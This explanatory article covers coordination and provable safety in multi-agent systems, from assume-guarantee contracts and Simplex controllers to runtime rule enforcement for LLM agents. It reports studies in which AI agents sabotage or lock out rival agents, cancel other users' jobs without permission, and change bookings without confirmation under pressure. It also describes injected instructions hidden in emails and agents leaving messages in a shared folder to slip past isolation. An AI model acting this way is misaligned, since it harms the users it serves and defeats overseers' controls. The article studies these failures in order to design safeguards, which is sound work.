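A group can also avoid going in circles without one common ranking. *Why Subagents?* describes a committee that accepts a change only if no member ends up worse off. If one member prefers pepperoni pizza and another prefers mushroom, the committee keeps whichever pizza it already has. The committee never pays to go round in a circle, because once a change has benefited a member, returning to the start would make that member worse off. The drawback is that this rule can prevent the group from acting. In front of the parked beds, any movement would harm either the battery's goal or the delivery's, so a robot with this rule might wait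 there longer than is sensible.

Some evidence suggests that competing modules learn better than a single one. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, gave a program several needs to keep in balance, much as a body regulates its temperature and water. One version combined all the needs into a single reward for one network, while another had a separate network for each need. The modular version learned from less experience, required little deliberate exploration and coped better with disturbances it hadn't met in training. A plausible reason is that different needs become urgent at different times, so the program goes to different places. This fits Nachum and colleagues' finding that switching between separate programs improves exploration.

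Disagreement can also reveal a mistake. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so a false one eventually contradicted an honest one. Averaging all the reports would have hidden the contradiction. Claude Mythos 5 kept its accuracy near 85% as the scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

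But groups of agents can easily lose such information. In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents chose between two options. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, but facts that only individual agents had should have led the group to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups using other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

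### Language-model agents with conflicting goals

The agents in these tests wanted the same outcome. Anthropic also tested agents with conflicting goals by asking three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. All the models tested soon came to treat the other agents as deliberate opponents and sabotaged their work. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of the 120 runs per model ended with one agent locking the others out or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, although the Mythos models often locked out their rivals before reaching one.

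No arbitration rule could have satisfied all three instructions. The useful response was to find out why the other agents were interfering and ask a person to decide, as agents did in many of the runs that ended well. Anthropic has released newer models since.

Goals can also conflict because agents work for different people. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which each agent served one user with a single coordinator that served them all. In one set of 25 scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The scores show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible:

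| Model | Coordinator | Team with messages | Team without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

The coordinators did far better than the teams but still fell far short of the best possible result. In larger teams, many agents never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16.

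Agents using GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other users' jobs without permission an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. The score measures total value, so an agent can raise it by cancelling a less important job, though the user who needed that job may reasonably object. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that a team has resolved its conflicts well.

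Another set of scenarios suggests that the teams mainly lacked a common scale of importance. Agents for four users had to get corrections into a shared program before a deadline, without enough time to include every correction. Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the best possible value, compared with 92% for a coordinator. The teams reached 97% when they had the release manager's order of priority and a lead agent that dropped the least important correction. Opus 5 teams did about as well with the order of priority alone.

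A simple rule in ordinary code also helped agents that placed group orders. The agents often paid before reading a message with another user's request. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a check that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. With the check, agents using Opus 5 honoured the request in 73.1% of attempts, compared with 45.5% without it.

An agent's role can also conflict with the standards that the whole system should meet. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, set up teams of agents with roles such as research director and cost analyst. The teams wrote business proposals and software for clients whose aims could conflict with ethics, such as raising a bank's profits at the expense of fair lending. The teams scored higher on business goals than a single agent using the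 same model, but lower on ethics, which was measured mainly by how well proposals followed the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. This was partly because it refused more requests, but the gap was still 2.27 points after the researchers excluded refusals. A language model graded most of the proposals, and people who graded 74 of them without knowing their source found the same gap. The researchers also tested Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, but they don't claim that every model shows the gap, and stronger models have appeared since.

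The records suggest two causes. First, agents concentrated on their own part of the task and neglected standards that applied to all of it. Second, when an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and passed their work to more cooperative colleagues, so its objection never reached the agent that wrote the proposal. Adding simple reviews didn't close the gap.

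## What can be guaranteed about the whole system

Suppose the hospital robot's power supply can deliver 10 amperes, and its wheel motors and shelf lift may each draw up to 6. An engineer tests them separately and finds that neither exceeds its limit. The first time the robot raises its shelf while climbing a ramp, the motors and lift together draw 12 amperes and the supply cuts out.

Both tests were correct, but a guarantee about the whole system also requires showing that the limits on the parts together keep the system within its overall limit. Limiting the motors and the lift to 5 amperes each would be enough, but the motors could then never draw 6 amperes, even with the lift idle. To share the supply more flexibly, the motors and the lift would have to coordinate, and the proof would have to cover that coordination.

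### Safe agents that are unsafe together

Permissions can combine in the same way. Suppose one agent can read patients' records but can't send anything out of the hospital, while another can email anyone but can't open the records. Neither can leak a record alone, but if they can exchange messages, the first can pass a record to the second, which can email it out.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that safe agents can form an unsafe team, using a model with only three capabilities. Write cl(A) for everything a system can reach if it starts with the set of capabilities A. The model has one rule, which is that a system with both u₁ and u₂ can reach f, and f is forbidden. Then

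cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

This couldn't happen if every rule needed only one capability, because one of the agents could already reach anything the pair could. Spera examined 900 records of agents using several tools and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed at least two capabilities at once. The figure doesn't show how often such steps are dangerous.

Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied this kind of combination for decades. The rest of the paper should be read with more caution, as it is a preprint and Spera has applied for a patent on the method. Spera also claims that added capabilities bring diminishing returns, but the paper's own example contradicts this. Adding u₂ to a system with no capabilities brings a gain of one, while adding it to a system that has u₁ brings a gain of two.

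When all the rules are known, a program can check a whole team quickly. It starts with everything the members can do and applies the rules until they add no new capabilities. Writing down every rule is harder, and a missing rule could be one that leads to a dangerous capability. In Spera's model, removing an agent can never make a safe team unsafe, but only because the model has no agents that restrain others. A real team could become less safe if it lost its reviewer.

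### Contracts that depend on each other

Engineers can reason more systematically about combinations of modules by giving each module a *contract*, which consists of an assumption about the module's surroundings and a guarantee that the module provides while the assumption holds. In *Contracts for system design*, Benveniste, Nickovic and colleagues (2018) present contracts as a complement to existing design methods.

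Suppose the robot has these two contracts:

- Perception refreshes the map every half second, assuming the robot stays under 1 metre per second.
- Navigation keeps the robot under 1 metre per second, assuming the map is at most half a second old.

Each module guarantees what the other assumes, but this does not ensure that the robot will always have a fresh map and a safe speed. If the robot is moving at an unsafe speed with a map from ten seconds ago, both assumptions are false, so neither module has broken its contract. *A Logical View of Composition* points out that concluding that both guarantees hold because each module guarantees what the other assumes is circular and unsound in general.

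It becomes sound if the contracts specify when each guarantee has to hold. Divide time into steps of a tenth of a second, and strengthen the contracts to

speed limit kept up to step k ⇒ map fresh up to step k + 1

map fresh up to step k ⇒ speed limit kept up to step k + 1

The robot starts at rest with a new map, so both guarantees hold at step 0. They therefore hold at step 1 and, by the same reasoning, at every later step. The extra step makes the guarantees harder for the modules to meet. Perception, for example, has to finish the next map on time whatever the robot does during that step.

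Abadi and Lamport (1995) put the argument another way in *Conjoining Specifications*. For either guarantee to fail, a module would have to break it while that module's own assumption had held so far, and the contract forbids that.

This argument works for *safety properties*, which can fail only at a particular moment, but not for guarantees that something will eventually happen. In Abadi and Lamport's example, two programs keep copying each other's number, with both numbers starting at 0. Each program guarantees that its number will always be 0 if the other's is, and together they do stay at 0. Each also guarantees that its number will eventually be 1 if the other's eventually is, yet neither number ever changes. Step-by-step reasoning can therefore show that the robot never exceeds its speed limit, but showing that it eventually delivers the medicine requires other methods.

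A single late map can undo both guarantees. Suppose perception takes 0.7 seconds to produce one map because the corridor is crowded. After half a second, navigation's assumption is false, and its contract no longer limits the robot's speed. If the robot speeds up, perception's assumption is false as well, and the next map can be even later. Once broken, contracts in this form never apply again, because each requires its assumption to have held at every earlier step.

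The designer could add a guarantee that depends on no assumption, for example by having a bottom layer stop the robot whenever the map is more than half a second old. The other contracts would also need rewriting so that they apply again once the robot has stopped.

### The Simplex design

Contracts are useful only if the modules keep them, and nobody may be able to prove that a complicated controller does. The *Simplex* design gets round this by pairing it with a simple controller that engineers have verified. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe its three parts:

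- an advanced controller, which performs well but may have bugs
- a baseline controller, which engineers have verified and which keeps the system within safe limits
- a decision module, also verified, which gives control to the baseline controller when the system is about to leave those limits.

For the hospital robot, the advanced controller could be a neural network that steers through crowds, and the baseline controller could just brake. The decision module has to switch to the baseline controller while braking can still prevent a collision, so it must account for how much worse the advanced controller could make the situation before the next check.

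Suppose the robot is moving at speed v towards a parked bed, and the decision module checks every T seconds. The advanced controller can accelerate at up to a, and the brakes slow the robot at a rate of b. It is safe to wait until the next check only if the distance to the bed is more than

vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b)

The first two terms add up to the furthest the robot could travel before the next check, and the last is its braking distance from the highest speed it could reach by then. At 1 metre per second, with a check every 0.1 seconds and acceleration and braking rates of 1 metre per second squared, the total is 0.1 + 0.005 + 0.605 = 0.71 metres.

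A decision module that used only the current braking distance, 0.5 metres, would act too late. With the bed 0.55 metres away, it would leave the advanced controller in charge. By the next check, the robot could be 0.445 metres from the bed and need 0.605 metres to stop.

The calculation also depends on physical conditions. If the floor is wet and the brakes slow the robot at only 0.8 metres per second squared, it needs 0.86 metres to stop. The margin must also allow for errors in the measured distance, delays in switching and the movement of other people. A larger margin is safer, but it makes the robot brake for beds that the advanced controller would have avoided.

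Giving every module its own independent pair of controllers isn't enough, as Phan and colleagues show with a small rover that recharges at power stations. When its battery runs low, the baseline controller for mission planning sends the rover back to the last station it visited. The navigation module guarantees that the return trip will take no more energy than the rover has used since leaving that station. A rover that left fully charged must therefore turn back before using half its charge, with some allowance for the time between checks.

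But only navigation's baseline controller provides this guarantee. If mission planning switched to its baseline controller while navigation kept its advanced one, the rover might take a longer way back and run out of power. The two modules therefore have to switch together.

Phan and colleagues used contracts to work out when each module should switch. Without contracts, a single decision module would have to consider every combination of advanced and baseline controllers, and ten modules have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. They proved that the rover never runs out of power and never hits a stationary obstacle. The proof assumes that the modules' computing time is negligible. It avoids circular reasoning by delaying one message in each feedback loop by a step, much like the extra step in the map contracts.

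### Proofs for the three designs

Under central control, one program can keep a table of how many amperes each module may draw from the power supply. An engineer has to prove that the entries never add up to more than 10 and that the modules obey them. Of the three designs, this one has the simplest proof, as long as the program does little else. A controller that also plans routes and schedules deliveries is much harder to check, because each added module multiplies the number of combined states. For this reason, Phan and colleagues advise against putting one large Simplex arrangement around an entire system.

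Under distributed control, the modules could share ten tokens, each allowing a draw of 1 ampere, and send spare ones to one another. An engineer can check each module separately to make sure that it never draws more than its tokens allow and that it deletes a token when it sends it. If every module passes, the total draw cannot exceed 10 amperes unless the network creates extra tokens, for example by delivering a message twice. A lost message destroys a token, which wastes capacity but is safe.

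Circular contracts arise again when modules rely on one another. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) addresses them in computer networks whose routers choose routes among themselves. It makes time an explicit part of what each router may assume about its neighbours, so an engineer can verify the routers one by one, in any order. Finding a statement that stays true at every step is also difficult. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) presents a method that searches for such statements component by component. Its example is a toy version of two-phase commit, a protocol that makes several databases either all accept a change or all abandon it. However, no method can prove a guarantee that the system cannot meet, and agreement is sometimes impossible when members fail.

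In a hierarchy, the slow layer could set budgets of 7 amperes for the motors and 3 for the lift, and each fast layer would only have to stay within its own. Changing the budgets is risky, because if the slow layer swaps the two figures and the lift receives its message first, the modules may briefly draw 14 amperes together. To prevent this, the slow layer has to lower one budget and wait for confirmation before it raises the other.

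That confirmation makes the hierarchy a feedback loop. According to *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024), ordinary contracts are enough when information flows one way through a chain of modules, but feedback requires a stricter kind. Matni and colleagues point out that accounting for errors in the model of the robot is still an open problem for layered designs.

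One clear advantage of a hierarchy is that, if the bottom layer has final control over braking, an engineer can prove without knowing anything about the layers above that the robot will stop for a bed. Central and distributed systems can gain the same advantage by adding a small, verified module with a veto. The veto covers only the dangers its designers chose, and it does not guarantee that the robot will deliver anything.

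### Why language models are harder to cover

A contract needs conditions that a program can check, such as "the map is at most half a second old". Nobody has an equally exact test for whether a summary includes everything important. Many of the jobs people give to language models have no complete specification, so nobody can prove that a model does them correctly.

The messages between these modules also cause problems. A program that requires a number can reject anything else, but a language-model agent may receive "the map should be fairly recent" and act on it. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov add that meaning can drift as agents pass messages on, even when no single message is obviously wrong. Older theories of coordination have no equivalent of this failure.

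A language model can also give different answers to the same input, but the step-by-step argument needs every guarantee to hold at every step. Even if failures are rare, the chance of at least one grows with the number of steps. In principle, a proof can handle this randomness by treating the model's random choices as one more input, but it then has to cover every answer the model might give.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, use the halting problem to derive a more basic limit for agents that can write and run programs. No program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. An agent could run a harmless program p and, if p finishes, run a dangerous program q. This agent is dangerous exactly when p stops. A test that was always right about such agents would therefore solve the halting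 problem, so no such test exists.

If the agent's memory and running time are limited, a test is possible, but it may be impractical because the problem is PSPACE-complete. Franco and Gershenson also agree with Spera that agents proven safe separately can be unsafe together.

These results are narrower than the title suggests. They rule out a test that classifies every agent correctly, but they allow one that rejects all the dangerous agents and some safe ones. They also depend on the agent being able to run any program. An agent that can only look up bookings and request refunds is far easier to check, and most practical attempts rely on such restrictions.

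### Guaranteeing the order of messages

One approach is to prove guarantees about how agents exchange messages, without proving anything about the model's answers. In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) ask the developer to write a single workflow that specifies who sends each message to whom, what type of data it contains and which agent makes each choice. Software then turns the workflow into a separate program for each agent. The resulting agents can't deadlock, meaning they can't all end up waiting for messages that will never come. A proof-checking program, Lean, has verified the mathematics.

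In one example, a planner sends its plan to an executor and sometimes also to a human reviewer. An orchestrator combines the executor's result with any comments from the reviewer. If it took messages as they arrived, the result could come before the comments, and the orchestrator couldn't determine whether any were coming. The software therefore adds a message from the planner to the orchestrator indicating whether a review is under way.

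The guarantee covers the workflow as written, even if the workflow is badly designed. In this example, the executor starts work without waiting for the reviewer, so a harmful plan could go ahead while the reviewer was still reading it. The language lets a developer require approval before an action, and the generated programs then preserve that order, but this doesn't ensure that the plan or the review is good.

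The method also works when a language model writes the workflow during a task. The model only has to produce a valid workflow, which is easier than writing several programs that never block one another.

### Rules enforced at run time

Another approach is to check each action just before it happens. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) tested this on an airline's customer-service agent, which had to get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking. Such a rule is usually a sentence in the agent's instructions, but Concordat turns it into a *state machine*, which lists the actions allowed in each situation. The model has no access to the tools that change bookings until the customer's latest message contains a "yes".

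The simulated customers were told to push back the first time the agent asked for confirmation, with "just do it and stop asking", for example:

| Model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
| GPT-4.1 | Standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

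The zeros were certain in advance, because the software that blocks a change and the score that counts violations use the same test for a "yes". That test is crude, and would accept "yes, but not that one". The standard agent's violations are the more useful result. With Haiku 5.5 and cooperative customers, that agent broke the rule in none of the 50 tasks, so an ordinary trial would not have revealed the problem. In the first set of Haiku runs under pressure, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still got full marks on the benchmark's own score, because the booking ended up as the customer wanted.

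The differences in tasks completed were too small to be statistically significant. In most of the runs that only the standard Haiku agent completed, the Concordat agent gave up and transferred the customer to a person. Stronger models than either are available and may resist pressure better.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses contracts that can refer to earlier actions. One contract requires approval before a refund and limits the refund to $42. Software checks each proposed action against the contracts and blocks any that would break one.

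They tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash on customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. The agent should complete requests that the procedures allow and block the rest:

| Method | Allowed requests completed | Forbidden requests blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the procedures | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 seconds |
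| Second model judges each action | 24% | 98% | 1.34 seconds |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.135 seconds |

With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden requests, while the contracts still blocked 98%. Much stronger models released since then may follow written procedures well enough to narrow the gap. The benchmark supplies its procedures in a structured form that is easier to turn into contracts than an ordinary policy document. Two of the three researchers work for a company that develops this kind of software.

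Checks on actions can't catch everything. Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks that used instructions hidden in emails and other material the agents read. The contracts reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3% without any component to detect the hidden text. In 82% of the attacks that still succeeded, the agent took no harmful action that the software could block. Some of these attacks only distracted the agent, and others affected what it wrote in its reply.

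*Soteria* (2026) also attaches conditions to an agent's tools and adds formal checks of the agent's plan. One of its rules requires the agent to look up a reservation before cancelling it.

Blocking an action without replacing it is like using Simplex without a baseline controller, because nothing takes over. Blocking a refund this way is fine, but blocking a moving robot's action could be dangerous. Xiao and colleagues' software blocks by default, but a contract can instead redirect the action to a safe alternative or refer it to a person.

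Most of these systems check one agent at a time. Two agents that each followed the $42 contract could still refund the same customer $84 in total, just as the motors and the lift together overloaded the supply. Xiao and colleagues describe their contracts as a first step towards combining guarantees from several agents.

### When the system doesn't run as drawn

Every proof applies to a model of the system, with specified modules and connections between them. Bollig and colleagues' guarantee assumes that agents communicate only through the channels in the workflow. The contracts in Xiao and colleagues' system apply only to actions that pass through their software. If agents find another way to communicate or act, the proof is still correct for the model, but it no longer applies to the system that is running.

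Agents that are meant to be isolated might, for example, start leaving messages for one another in a folder they can all access. A guarantee that relied on their isolation would then no longer apply.
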